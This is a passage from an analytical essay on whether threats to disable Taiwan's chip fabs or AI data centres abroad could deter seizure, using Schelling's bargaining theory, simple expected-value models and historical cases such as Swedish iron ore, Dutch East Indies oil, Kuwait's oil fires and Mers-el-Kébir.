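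Less is public about Saudi Arabia. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that the US attached security and reporting requirements when it approved chip exports there. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", data centres where a foreign government's own law would protect its data. Such an arrangement could help in a legal dispute, but a government willing to send troops into a data centre probably wouldn't respect it.

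All these safeguards are meant to stop chips from being diverted to China or accessed by unauthorised users. None of the published terms covers a takeover by the host government or an invader. They don't mention remote shutdown either, though confidential terms might. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026, so the physical danger there is real.

### If a host government seized a centre

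Suppose an American company operates a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in a friendly country. A new government comes to power there, quarrels with the United States, sends troops to the site and orders the local staff to keep the machines running.

Staff in other countries could close accounts and delete the keys to the stored models within minutes, provided they still had a connection. If the troops had cut it first, the people inside would have to do this, at some risk to themselves. The company could move its customers elsewhere if it had spare capacity. If Nvidia's description of the chips is accurate, the company couldn't stop them remotely. Over the following months, the company and Washington could withhold replacement chips, spare parts and software support.

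A host country that seized a data centre would keep the building, the power supply and the chips. It could train its own models, run published ones or sell the chips abroad. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, another AI chip, is much harder to steal. The data centre would lose value as its chips became outdated.

Against this, the host would lose the partnership, including future chips and investment. Say the chips are worth 40 to it, the models 30 and the partnership 60, all invented numbers. If *e* is the chance that the company erases the models in time, seizing the centre is worth

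40 + 30 × (1 − *e*) − 60.

Seizing the centre is worth 10 to the host if there is no chance of erasure and −20 if erasure is certain, so the host seizes it in the first case and leaves it alone in the second. The host is deterred if it thinks the chance of erasure is above one in three. An off-switch in the chips would lower the value further, to −60, but would not change the decision.

The switch matters if the host expects to lose the partnership anyway, perhaps because Washington has announced an end to chip sales. The 60 then no longer counts, and the host gains 40 by seizing the chips even if erasure is certain. Pham and Scholten's point about trade applies here too, because a government that expects to be cut off has less reason to hold back.

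Announcing the plan to erase models would do the company little harm, but it might also add little deterrence, since a host would expect any careful developer to erase them. Announcing a plan to disable the chips would be riskier. An American official quoted by the UAE Embassy describes clusters in the UAE as "used and owned by G42". An American threat to disable those clusters would target a partner's property, and the partner might then buy from someone else. A host planning a seizure would also learn to cut the data centre's connections first.

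A coup makes the decision harder because two groups may claim to be the lawful government. Suspending the service and locking the models would give the company time, and it could reverse both once it knew who was in charge.

A host government may never send troops to seize a data centre. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, warns investors that a state can change its tax, energy, data or security rules once a data centre is too expensive to move. Brookings adds that local law may let governments compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. A company could plausibly threaten to erase its models if soldiers entered the building, but hardly over a new tax or a request for one customer's records. A patient government could take control through a series of such demands, none serious enough to trigger the threat.

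## Would the threat be believed and carried out?

A threat to erase an AI model is easy to believe because its owner would lose little. The threat against TSMC's fabs would work only if Beijing believed that Taiwan would wreck its own main industry during a war it might be losing.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why such threats are hard to make. A country that threatens to fight back if attacked would want to do so anyway, but one that threatens an act that would hurt both sides doesn't want to carry it out, before or after the attack. Schelling's examples include ramming a car that won't give way and calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threat is useful only while it might still change the other side's mind, so whoever makes it would like to be bound to it beforehand and free of it if it fails. This is known as the commitment problem.

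### Working backwards from the invasion

Suppose China has invaded and Taiwan's government must choose whether to destroy the fabs. Suppose also, in invented units, that destroying them would harm Taiwan by 40, while keeping them from China would benefit Taiwan by 10. Taiwan would be 30 worse off than if it spared the fabs, so it would spare them. Beijing can work this out before it invades, so it would ignore the threat.

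That example leaves out how the war is going. If Taiwan wins, it keeps the fabs, so destroying them costs the full 40 and denies China nothing. If Taiwan loses, the fabs are gone anyway. Let *w* be the government's estimate of the chance that it will lose, and suppose for now that it sees no value in working fabs under occupation. Destroying them is then worth

10 × *w* − 40 × (1 − *w*),

which is positive only when *w* is above 0.8. The threat becomes believable when Taiwan is nearly beaten, and by then ministers may no longer be able to reach the fabs. The government might also care about the people who would need jobs under occupation. If it values working fabs at more than 10 for their sake, destroying them never pays, however badly the war is going.

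Beijing can try to raise that value by promising to treat the industry well. According to a yam News summary, a Beijing social media account offered assurances to TSMC and the Taiwanese public in August 2026. These would raise the value for anyone who believed them.

The threat can deter Beijing even if Beijing isn't certain that someone would disable the fabs. In the earlier example where the fabs may well survive a war, invading was worth 7.2 to China, and a fully believed threat would lower that value by 22.2. The threat therefore changes China's decision if Beijing thinks the chance that someone would carry it out is more than about one in three (7.2/22.2).

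In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives a reason not to put the chance of the threat being carried out at zero. A responsible government, he thinks, can't easily appear irrational when that would be useful, but it can't guarantee its own moderation either. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere would bring full retaliation against the Soviet Union. This fitted badly with his own policy of proportionate responses, but Schelling thought that announcing it made such retaliation more likely. In Taiwan, a panicking minister or an angry officer might wreck a fab that a calm cabinet would spare. That possibility might worry Beijing, but panic alone seems unlikely to raise the chance to one in three.

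### Who would give the order

The calculation looks different for each party that might disable the fabs.

| Decider | Main gain | Main loss | What it controls once war begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government | China wins less | The island's main industry, and something to bargain with | Troops and police near the fabs, while the chain of command lasts |
| TSMC | A captor can't use its secrets or compete with its plants abroad | Most of its capacity, and perhaps its staff's safety | The buildings and machines, until soldiers arrive |
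| Washington | China doesn't get leading-edge production | Chips that American firms need, and Taiwanese goodwill | Weapons that might reach the island, and export rules |
| The Dutch government and ASML | China can't run the EUV machines | Trade with China, and customers' trust | Parts, service and the reported remote shutdown |

Taiwan's government has the best claim to decide whether to destroy the fabs, since its own people would bear most of the loss. It also has a reason to wait that is not included in the arithmetic, because working fabs would be one of the few things it could offer in talks over a ceasefire or a surrender.

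TSMC's managers would be in a similar position. As long as Taiwan might still win, they would want to save the company's most valuable plants. Once defeat was certain, TSMC's foreign shareholders might prefer ruined fabs to a state-run competitor, but the managers and engineers on the island would have to answer to the new authorities for any sabotage. According to Robbins, TSMC officials told Bloomberg in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force. They were predicting that a captured TSMC would fail, without offering to sabotage it themselves.

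Washington has the most to gain strategically from keeping the fabs out of China's hands, and the loss it would suffer from disabling them is shrinking. Suppose it values denying them to China at 30 and the loss of their chips at 35. It would then leave them intact, but if new plants in Arizona cut the loss to 25, it would disable them. Donald Trump said in March 2025 that a Chinese invasion would be "catastrophic", but that TSMC's American investment would at least leave the United States with a very big part of the business, the Taipei Times reports. Beijing might conclude from this that Washington could manage without the fabs in Taiwan, but also that it had less reason to defend them. Seth Moulton, the congressman whose remarks about blowing up TSMC caused an uproar in 2023, shared the second concern. He said that telling the world America no longer needed Taiwan's chips would make war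 more likely, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023).

Hioe (2023) calls an American attack on Taiwan's chip factories an act of war against Taiwan that its forces would resist. The United States would then be fighting the forces it was supposed to be helping, unless Taiwan's government had agreed to the attack or had already fallen.

The Dutch would lose less than any of the others if the machines stopped, because ASML has already sold them. But European manufacturers need Taiwan's chips, and China could punish Dutch companies for years afterwards. If China looked likely to win, a Dutch cabinet might hold back to protect future trade. ASML would also have to consider whether its other customers would still trust it.

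### Public vows

McKinney and Harris want Taiwan's leaders to announce that they will never let an adversary have the industry. In the example above, sparing the fabs leaves Taiwan 30 better off than destroying them, so this vow works only if breaking it would leave the leaders more than 30 worse off.

It's hard to see who would punish a leader for backing down. James Fearon's argument, which McKinney and Harris cite, relies on voters to do so. But Taiwanese voters might well be angrier at a leader who carried out the threat, and after a conquest there would be no free elections in which to punish anyone. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, calls a democracy's electorate the "final court of appeals" for its foreign policy. A vow doesn't bind a leader much if voters want it broken.

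A country may also carry out a threat so that its later threats are believed. Schelling points out that a party that expects to keep bargaining with the same opponent can pledge its reputation with that opponent. But a government facing conquest has little future bargaining to protect. Myerson thinks neutral countries are usually the best judges of whether a state has acted as it promised, and their approval is valuable to it. But most neutral countries buy products that contain Taiwanese chips, and they would probably be relieved if Taiwan did not carry out its threat.

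A vow would also have to survive changes of government. Taiwan elects a president every four years, and a new president could renounce the vow in one speech.

### Letting someone else decide

Schelling suggests handing the threat to an agent whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying it out, and who wouldn't suffer the further consequences. McKinney similarly argues that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible.

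They fit only half of Schelling's description. They would escape most of the damage to Taiwan, so they should find the decision easier than Taipei would. But nobody pays ASML to stop its customers' machines, and its reputation depends on keeping them running. To make ASML the kind of agent Schelling described, governments would have to compensate it for acting and penalise it for refusing, perhaps through a contract signed in peacetime, which McKinney doesn't propose.

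It also matters whose instructions the agent would follow. If ASML acted only when Taiwan's government asked, Taipei would still have to choose to lose the fabs, so the commitment problem would remain. The threat would be more believable if the Dutch government could act alone, but then a foreign cabinet would decide whether to disable the fabs while their owners might still be fighting for them.

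Adding more deciders can make the threat more or less likely to be carried out. Suppose Taipei, TSMC and ASML each independently have a 50% chance of acting. The chance that the fabs are disabled is 87.5% if any one of them can do it alone, but 12.5% if all three must agree. Beijing would take the threat more seriously if any one could act alone, but then any of the three could also make a disastrous mistake.

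### An automatic trigger

The most radical remedy is to give no one a choice about carrying out the threat once war has begun. McKinney and Harris proposed a mechanism that would act once someone had confirmed an invasion, and McKinney has repeated the advice that TSMC should have a self-destruct mechanism, according to ThePrint's *US scholar’s advice for Taiwan's top chipmaker*.

Schelling explains the appeal with the legal idea of the "last clear chance", the last point at which someone could have prevented an accident. A driver who visibly can't stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who has to give way. A trigger that Taiwan couldn't switch off would leave the last clear chance to Beijing, provided Beijing knew about the trigger and believed it worked.

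The trigger could also go off by mistake when there has been no invasion. If the chance of this is 1% each year, the chance of at least one false activation is nearly 10% over ten years and about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep the 20-year risk to about 2%, the designers would have to reduce the yearly chance to 0.1%. They couldn't test the whole system by letting it run, and they would have almost no experience of real invasions to learn from.

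Whether such a risk is worth taking depends on how much the trigger reduces the chance of war. Suppose an invasion would do Taiwan 200 units of harm, and the trigger lowers the chance of one over 20 years from 20% to 15%. This prevents 10 units of harm on average. If China invades anyway, the trigger adds a net 30 units of harm, which at a 15% chance averages 4.5. False activation does 40 units of harm, which at an 18% chance averages about 7.3. Taiwan ends up 1.8 units worse off with the trigger. With a yearly error rate of 0.1%, false activation does only 0.8 units of harm on average, and Taiwan ends up 4.7 units better off. The idea is defensible only if the machine is extremely reliable and the threat has a real effect on Beijing.

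A false alarm would also reduce the threat's deterrent effect. Myerson writes that a threat deters in proportion to the chance that it follows a provocation minus the chance that it follows good behaviour. Say a sensitive trigger would catch 95% of invasions but has an 18% chance of going off without one. The difference is 77 percentage points. A stricter trigger that almost never went off by mistake but caught only 60% of invasions would deter less. The designers would have to trade one kind of error against the other, and China could exploit either. It could stage an exercise realistic enough to set off a sensitive trigger, and so ruin Taiwan's industry without fighting. (A false activation in a crisis could also start a war.)

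Even defining an invasion would be hard. China might blockade Taiwan, seize a small outlying island or land troops by invitation after a coup. Myerson warns that no finite number of words can mark the exact boundary of what a threat forbids, and that an opponent may find an unexpected way to comply with the threat's literal terms. He would rather state general principles and let sympathetic observers interpret them, but an automatic mechanism can't work that way. A person could judge the unclear cases, but Beijing would then again have to guess what that person would decide.

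### A smaller threat

Schelling writes that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Demolishing TSMC may well be too large. Taiwan might lose only 5 from a shutdown that the owners could reverse, and might value denying China the factories at 7, a figure that allows for the chance that an occupier finds a way to restart the machines. Taiwan would then choose to carry out the shutdown without needing a vow, an agent or a trigger.

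McKinney thinks the deterrent weakens if China might eventually get the fabs working. That is true if Beijing thinks both threats are equally likely to be carried out. But suppose we score the denial at 10 for demolition and 7 for a remote shutdown, and Beijing sees a 10% chance of demolition and an 80% chance of a shutdown. The expected denial is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 from demolition and 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 from the shutdown. McKinney attributes the shutdown's credibility to Dutch involvement, but its lower cost probably matters more. An actual shutdown might be much easier to reverse than this example assumes, though.

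Shutting the machines down first and destroying them only if troops advanced on the fabs would also make the threat a little more credible. A shutdown would harm Taiwan little enough for the threat of one to be believed, and it would show that Taiwan was serious, although Taiwan might still not want to destroy the machines.

### Harm to the world and to Taiwan's own defence

Michèle Flournoy objected to destroying TSMC because it would harm everyone else. She expected the world economy to lose $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replied that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and he called her position the opposite of deterrence.

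Moulton gave a different answer on the 2023 panel where Flournoy raised it. According to Taipei Times' *Edited video contorts US official's TSMC comments* (2023), he said the United States could face the same economic consequences if China seized TSMC. That could happen if Beijing cut off American customers or Washington refused to buy from the new owners. In either case, destroying the fabs would cost the United States much less than Flournoy's figure, because it would have lost the chips anyway.

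McKinney is right that the prospect of a larger loss gives Beijing more reason not to invade, but Flournoy is right that destroying the fabs after an invasion would make a terrible situation worse. McKinney explains why Washington should want Beijing to believe the threat, but not why anyone would carry it out once it had failed to prevent an invasion. He also overlooks the possibility that the invasion might fail, in which case a free Taiwan with intact fabs could start supplying the world again within months. Allies would therefore probably spend the first days of a war urging Taipei not to destroy the fabs.

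Taiwan's own forces might also need the chips. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan couldn't build the missiles it needs without TSMC, so destroying the company would help China. This matters less in a short war, because an advanced wafer takes months to make. Missiles fired in the first weeks would contain chips that already existed, and Taiwan could stockpile more in peacetime. Many weapons also use older chips, which shutting down the EUV machines wouldn't affect. The objection is stronger for a long blockade, when Taiwan's factories might have to make weapons that could no longer arrive by ship. Disabling the fabs early would then be a mistake, which would give Beijing another reason to expect Taiwan to wait.

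The same article argues that the threat is unlikely to work once the invasion has begun, because deterrence normally puts the enemy's assets at risk, not one's own, and has already failed by the time troops are crossing the strait. A two-step threat might still influence how far the troops advance. Otherwise, the article is right that carrying out the threat can't undo the invasion, so Beijing may expect Taiwan not to follow through.

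### What Taiwan's leaders have said

McKinney and Harris expected the Taiwanese to have "grave concerns" and called making the threat credible a major challenge. They thought this might still be easier than convincing Beijing that Taiwan and the United States would risk a great-power war. They also argued that refusing even to consider economic self-harm would signal a dangerous unwillingness to take risks. The National Interest replied that a signal isn't effective just because it is costly.

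Taiwanese officials have shown no interest in making this threat. In October 2022, after Bloomberg reported on American contingency planning, Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, denied that anyone was planning to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. The defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that none of the military's war games had included an evacuation. Taiwan News, reporting these denials, wrote that the White House's contingency plan included destroying the plants, but Bloomberg's article, as republished by The Edge Singapore, attributed the idea of threatening to destroy them to some former officials.

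Chiu was blunter on 8 May 2023, when reporters asked him about Moulton. According to Taiwan News, he said that anyone who wanted to bomb a facility in Taiwan, even for defensive purposes, had gone beyond the norms of defence. He added that the armed forces had a duty to protect the island's people, materials and strategic resources, and wouldn't tolerate such an attack. He was responding to an American threat, so he didn't explicitly rule out Taiwan destroying the fabs itself. But he described them as something for the armed forces to defend, and Beijing would reasonably conclude that the armed forces had no plans to destroy them.

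Politicians from both main parties also objected. Hung Mong-kai of the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, said the idea made it seem like a crime to own a precious jade. Liu Shih-fang of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) blamed the uproar on a Chinese campaign to manipulate opinion, and the premier, Chen Chien-jen, told journalists to check the full remarks, according to FTV News. A future leader would find it hard to make a threat that Beijing took seriously if both the government and the opposition rejected the idea.

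These refusals don't rule out McKinney's view that Taiwan adopted a modified version of his idea in 2024. A government may reject bombs and still be glad that Beijing worries about a remote shutdown, especially if it doesn't have to promise to order one.

More recent statements focus on ordinary military defence. Chiu's successor, Wellington Koo, said in May 2025 that Taiwan's forces must be highly combat-ready by 2027 to deter an invasion, the Taipei Times (2025) reports. Three days earlier, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had told the Senate that deterrence meant making a conflict "cost more than what it's worth". That could mean threatening the fabs, but it could equally mean using mines and missiles. In February 2026 Koo was pressing for a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $40 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could be defense breach if special budget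 not passed* (2026). Taiwan's government evidently hopes to keep the fabs, since it wants to spend this much on stopping an invasion.

### How Beijing uses the story

The idea has been useful to Chinese propagandists whether or not it deters anyone. Robbins reports that by April 2022, messages that Doublethink Lab tracked claimed the United States was "hollowing out" TSMC and would move the company to America as soon as tensions rose. After Bloomberg's report that October, new messages said that a plane carrying TSMC to the United States had taken off and that the DPP was selling the company to the Americans.

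Chinese state media accounts began discussing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, according to David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations. When Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, gave Robert O'Brien an award after his remarks about the factories, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the DPP authorities had been "selling Taiwan away". In May, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, carried the Moulton clip under the title "Bomb TSMC to contain the mainland". Taiwan's foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said some media had used the clip to suggest that many Americans supported bombing the company.

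The story was still circulating in August 2026, when the yam News commentary began by saying that the American side had claimed since 2021 that it would destroy TSMC if China attacked. But the article the commentary goes on to describe left the destruction to Taiwan. The commentary adds that O'Brien has clarified three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would really destroy the company.

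McKinney and Harris want Beijing to believe that Taiwan would disable the fabs only if China invaded, but the Chinese propaganda campaign leaves out the invasion and portrays the Americans as responsible. Whenever Taipei or Washington responds with a denial, it also signals to Beijing that nobody intends to carry out the threat. China's leaders may not believe their own propaganda, but it helps them by straining Taiwan's relations with the United States and by prompting the officials who might carry out the threat to disown it.

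### Trust in the United States and the will to fight

Sacks plausibly claims that such talk makes the Taiwanese less willing to resist, but he offers no survey evidence. Robbins notes that the DPP did poorly in the November 2022 local elections, during which Taiwanese politicians discussed the TSMC claims, but adds that the reasons may have been unrelated.

The peer-reviewed study *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* shows how much anti-American material was circulating. Its data include 140,314 items that users of Line, Taiwan's most popular messaging app, sent to a volunteer fact-checking project. The volunteers judged 47% of them to be rumours. The researchers used a language model to sort the misinformation into 34 topics. The largest of the leading election topics was attacks on relations with the United States, with 10,826 items, compared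 with 2,371 attacking the DPP.

About 52% of the misinformation about the United States portrayed it as weak or in decline, for example by claiming that its debts were pushing down Taiwanese wages. Other messages questioned its motives, such as a claim that Americans see Taiwan as a cheap investment in a war with China. A story about blowing up TSMC fits with these messages about motives. A quarter of the messages about the United States concerned technology, a category that covers far more than chip factories.

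The study records which rumours people saw and reported, not whether they believed them. Users choose what to send to the fact-checkers, so the most common rumours in the data may not be the most persuasive. The researchers found misinformation most common in groups that already leaned towards the opposition and were friendlier to China, where it may have changed few minds. The DPP kept the presidency in 2024 with 40% of the vote in a three-way race, but voters had many other concerns, so the result doesn't show much about how persuasive the TSMC story was.

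A survey experiment could test whether it matters who makes the threat. One group would read about an American plan to destroy TSMC, another about a Taiwanese plan, and a third would read an unrelated article. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they trusted the United States and whether they would support fighting an invasion. If support fell only among those who read about the American plan, that would strengthen McKinney and Harris's case that Taiwan should make the threat.

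The rest of McKinney and Harris's package relies on Taiwanese people being willing to resist an occupation. They cite research showing that Taiwanese people differ in how much they support fighting even to defend the island. If talk of sacrificing the chip factories persuaded more of them that resistance was pointless, China could expect an easier occupation, and the threat might encourage the invasion it was meant to deter.

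## Earlier threats to destroy a resource rather than lose it

Governments have had to choose between destroying mines, oilfields or warships and losing them to an invader, but none has yet faced that choice over a leading-edge chip factory. Useful points of comparison are whether anyone announced the threat, whether the attacker came anyway, and how much the destruction denied the attacker and for how long.

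| Case | Did anyone announce the threat? | Did the attacker come? | How much did it deny? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish iron ore, 1939–45 | Only in private, to German trade delegates | No | Nothing, since Sweden kept selling the ore | – |
| Dutch East Indies oil, 1942 | Yes, in 1940 | Yes | About 60% of output in the first year | Mostly under two years |
| Kuwaiti oil, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Nearly all output at first | About two years |
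| Middle Eastern oil, from 1949 | No | No | Nothing | – |
| French fleet, 1940 | To the French, on the day | Yes, in 1942 | One battleship sunk, others damaged | For good in one case, until repair in the others |

### Sweden's iron ore

McKinney and Harris cite Sweden's threat to its iron ore mines as a precedent. Their only source for it is a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a participant who ran the commercial department of Sweden's foreign ministry early in the war and dealt with German trade delegations.

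Germany wanted Sweden's iron ore, which was about 60% iron, compared with 30% for Germany's own. According to *Lessons from Small-State Deterrence* (Nickels, 2025), Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's rearmament economy, said before the war that a strike in Sweden would ruin German heavy arms production.

The threat was much less public than its use as a precedent suggests. Hägglöf recalled telling German delegates "several times" that blowing up the power stations the mines relied on would be "the action of a moment". Nickels found no public statement of this threat, and it's unclear whether the warning ever reached Hitler or his generals. In April 1943, the ball-bearing maker SKF completed a plan to destroy its Gothenburg plant if Germany invaded, but neither the company nor the government announced it.

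Germany never invaded Sweden, but Hägglöf himself attributed this mainly to "the simple fact that Hitler had other plans to pursue", rather than to the threat. The quotation appears in *Sweden's Foreign Policy Toward Nazi Germany During World War II* (Saxonberg, 1984), an undergraduate thesis that draws on Swedish memoirs and economic histories.

There may have been no German invasion of Sweden to deter. Gilmour (2025), in *Justifiable caution*, finds no evidence of an actual German plan to invade in 1940. That February, German planners did suggest sending a small force to secure the ore railway. Saxonberg reproduces a German document that seems to describe a larger operation to occupy the northern ore fields. The planners removed Sweden from that plan on 1 March 1940, but neither Gilmour nor Saxonberg connects the change to the power stations. In 1943 a German general drew up a plan to attack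 Sweden if the Allies landed in Scandinavia, but by the end of the year his superiors had moved the necessary troops elsewhere.

Sweden also gave Germany most of what an invasion could have won, by selling it the ore and letting German soldiers cross Swedish territory. Golson (2011), in *The economics of neutrality*, argues that neutral states generally kept their independence by offering economic concessions to make up for military weakness. The threat may still have helped, because Germany had more reason to trade if an invasion would leave it with a wrecked mine, but the trade could have been enough without the threat.

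Germany also needed the ore less as the war went on. After France surrendered, Germany could draw on French mines. The economic historian Martin Fritz, whom Saxonberg cites, concludes that an acute shortage of ore never held back German steel production, although Swedish ore saved labour and rail transport. Hitler thought that occupied Russia could supply ore too. These substitutes would have weakened any threat to destroy the mines, just as China's own chips would weaken a threat to the fabs.

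Foreign governments made more serious plans to wreck the mines than Sweden did, and none of them intended to wait for Sweden's permission. Gilmour reports that in April 1939 a British diplomat told a Swedish negotiator, "I'm afraid that we have to destroy your mines". In early 1940 Britain and France prepared to land in Norway and seize the ore fields, using aid to Finland as a pretext. German military intelligence meanwhile planned to sabotage the mines, railways and power supply if the Allies landed. Hitler stopped that plan because he feared it would reveal his coming invasion of Norway.

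### Public warnings in Switzerland and Romania

Switzerland came closer to what McKinney and Harris recommend. In July 1940 its army chief, Henri Guisan, announced a plan to defend a mountain stronghold, and the country publicly warned that it would destroy important transport links if Germany invaded. That August, the German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, told Hitler that the Swiss were determined to resist with all their might. Halder didn't mention railways or tunnels, so he might have meant only Swiss soldiers. Nickels thinks the German generals were briefly deterred, but that the coming campaigns against Britain and the Soviet Union did more to save Switzerland.

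The first German plan to invade Switzerland called for surprise attacks from several directions, partly to protect Swiss arms centres from destruction. If China's generals wanted Taiwan's fabs, a threat to disable the fabs could give them a similar reason to strike faster and with less warning.

King Carol of Romania threatened through an intermediary to destroy his country's oilfields if the Axis invaded, but he also sent contradictory messages. The threat ended when a general overthrew him in September 1940, and Romania joined the Axis two months later with its oil industry still working.

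Czechoslovakia made no such threat, and Nickels doubts that one would have helped. Göring wanted the Skoda arms works, but Hitler wanted to destroy the Czechoslovak state and would have been content to see the factory destroyed too. Threatening to deny gains can't deter a leader who doesn't care about them, even if his ministers do.

### The Dutch East Indies in 1942

The army of the Dutch colony that is now Indonesia made a much clearer threat. In August 1940 it announced that it was ready to blow up the colony's oil installations if Japan attacked, according to a newspaper report from that month, *Indies Ready To Blow Up Oil Stocks If Japan Invades*. A spokesman pointed out that Japan depended on this oil. The army claimed that it could wreck the installations within minutes, so badly that they could not be repaired for more than a year.

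Japan invaded the Dutch East Indies in January 1942 despite the Dutch threat to damage the oil fields. The United States, Britain and the Dutch had already cut off Japan's oil, so it had no peacetime supply left to lose by attacking. Japanese planners expected the Dutch to carry out the threat, so they counted on little oil in the first year and sent drilling crews in behind the troops.

Japanese commanders tried to stop the demolition with a threat of their own. After capturing Tarakan, an oil island off Borneo that the Dutch had already wrecked, they sent captured Dutch officers to the refinery port of Balikpapan to warn that the Japanese would kill the Dutch there if they damaged the installations. The Dutch destroyed the installations anyway, and Japanese soldiers later executed about 78 people in reprisal. A Chinese commander could make the same threat to TSMC's engineers, who might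 be less willing to defy it.

At Palembang on Sumatra, the largest oil centre, the Japanese relied on speed, dropping paratroops near the two refineries on 14 February, before the Dutch expected an attack. They took one refinery with little serious damage, although the other burned. The Dutch had been preparing the demolition for two years, and newspapers wrongly reported that it was thorough.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied Japan's war economy after its surrender, put the region's oil output at about 40% of its pre-war level in 1942 and about three-quarters in 1943. Japan therefore went without roughly 0.85 of a year's pre-war production over those two years (0.6 + 0.25). That was a real loss for a country at war, but much less than the army's claim of a year beyond repair seemed to imply, because the fields were producing again within months.

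Results varied from place to place. Time's *OIL*, a 1945 report from Tarakan, said the Japanese had never restored the island's pre-war output of 400,000 barrels a month. Later accounts put output at about 350,000 barrels a month by early 1944, so the shortfall may have been only an eighth. The retreating Japanese then set the fields on fire themselves, and the Allies expected repairs to take four to eight months.

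American submarines finally deprived Japan of the oil by sinking so many of its tankers that much of the oil never arrived. This fits David Sacks's argument for the Council on Foreign Relations that cutting off a captured plant can be enough, but the submarines had to keep sinking ships for years.

### Kuwait in 1991

Kuwait didn't destroy its oilfields when Iraq invaded in August 1990, and Iraq captured them in working order. In September Saddam Hussein threatened to destroy the region's oilfields if sanctions strangled Iraq, and his soldiers placed explosives at Kuwait's wells.

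Iraq's threat to destroy Kuwait's oilfields was credible because they belonged to someone else and Iraq expected to lose them if it was defeated. President George H.W. Bush tried to give Iraq a reason not to carry it out. In a letter to Saddam Hussein in January 1991, he warned that the United States would not tolerate the destruction of the oilfields or the use of chemical weapons, and threatened severe consequences for either. Iraq refrained from using chemical weapons but set more than 600 wells on fire. Either the warning had no effect on the order to burn the wells, or Saddam decided that he had little more to lose.

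The threat to the wells didn't deter the American-led coalition. Its members had already decided to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and Saudi Arabia had raised production enough to replace much of the lost Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil.

Many experts expected the fires in Kuwait to burn for years, but firefighters put out the last one in November 1991, about nine months after the country's liberation. Kuwait's oil output returned to roughly its pre-invasion level in 1993. The Dutch had also overestimated how long their damage would last. In both cases the repairers had outside help or had brought their own specialists, and the oil was still in the ground.

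### The secret plan for Middle Eastern oil

In the late 1940s American planners doubted that they could hold the Persian Gulf if the Soviet Union attacked. In January 1949 President Truman approved NSC 26/2, a policy of disabling the region's oil industry before Soviet forces could use it. The United States and Britain prepared the plan with the oil companies, whose employees would have carried out much of the work. They didn't tell the host governments, and the public learned the details only decades later from declassified papers.

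A secret plan can limit the damage from an invasion, but it can't deter one unless the other side finds out about it. The Soviet Union never invaded the Gulf, and nothing suggests that this plan was the reason. The plan is therefore poor evidence for deterrence, but it shows how governments prepare when they expect to have to carry out such a plan.

The planners had to rely on people they didn't fully control. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British company's staff left, and Britain lost the people who would have disabled the Iranian facilities. ASML or TSMC employees could also be missing when a government needed them, perhaps because their employer had evacuated them.

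By 1957 a revised American policy put more weight on conserving the oil, including by sealing wells so that the West could reopen them after a war. A remote shutdown of chipmaking machines, which McKinney now prefers to demolition, would have the same appeal.

Washington avoided an argument with its partners by keeping the plan secret, but this also left them no say in it. If Saudi Arabia had discovered that its American oil company was preparing to disable the country's main source of income, the plan could have damaged the alliance it was supposed to protect. Taiwan would have the same reason to resent an American plan to disable its fabs.

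### Mers-el-Kébir and an ally's consent

Robert O'Brien compared keeping Taiwan's factories out of Chinese hands to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. France had just signed an armistice with Germany, and Britain feared that Germany would take over the French navy, though Germany had promised not to use its ships. Admiral Darlan, the head of the French navy, had assured the British that Germany would never get the ships and had ordered his captains to sink them if Germany tried to take them.

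Britain's war cabinet didn't think it could stake the country's survival on either promise. On 3 July a British force arrived off Mers-el-Kébir, a naval base in French Algeria, and gave the French admiral the choice of joining the British, sailing to a British port, taking his ships to the French West Indies or sinking them. When the talks failed, the British opened fire, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors, sinking one battleship and damaging two others. A fourth battleship, the *Strasbourg*, escaped to Toulon in southern France.

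The attack shows that an ally may destroy an asset without its owner's consent, and many historians think it helped convince Washington that Britain would fight on. But it only partly succeeded. The French repaired the two damaged battleships well enough to move them to Toulon too. The new French government at Vichy broke off diplomatic relations with Britain, and the killings embittered many people Britain wanted on its side.

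In November 1942 German troops entered Toulon to seize the French fleet. French crews sank about 77 vessels, including all three battleships that had survived Mers-el-Kébir. They were following Darlan's order, which Britain had refused to rely on two years earlier. British ministers couldn't have known in 1940 that the crews would carry it out, and a mistake might have lost them the war, so they may still have been right to attack. But Toulon shows that an owner who promises to destroy its own property has to convince its friends as well as its enemy. If Washington came to doubt that Taipei would disable the fabs, it might feel pressed to act first.

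The British got a better result at Alexandria in Egypt, where another French squadron shared a harbour with the British fleet. The two admirals negotiated, and the French unloaded their fuel and removed parts of their guns. Nobody died, and the ships joined the Allies in 1943. This worked because the French admiral agreed and the step was reversible, which is an argument for settling any shutdown of the fabs with Taiwan in peacetime.

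O'Brien's comparison also leaves out that France had stopped fighting when Britain attacked its ships, whereas Taiwan might still be defending itself. Britain could offer to let the ships sail to safety, but a fab can't be moved. A captured battleship could have fired on British convoys within months, while a captured fab would need staff and foreign parts before it produced anything of military use.

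### What is different about fabs

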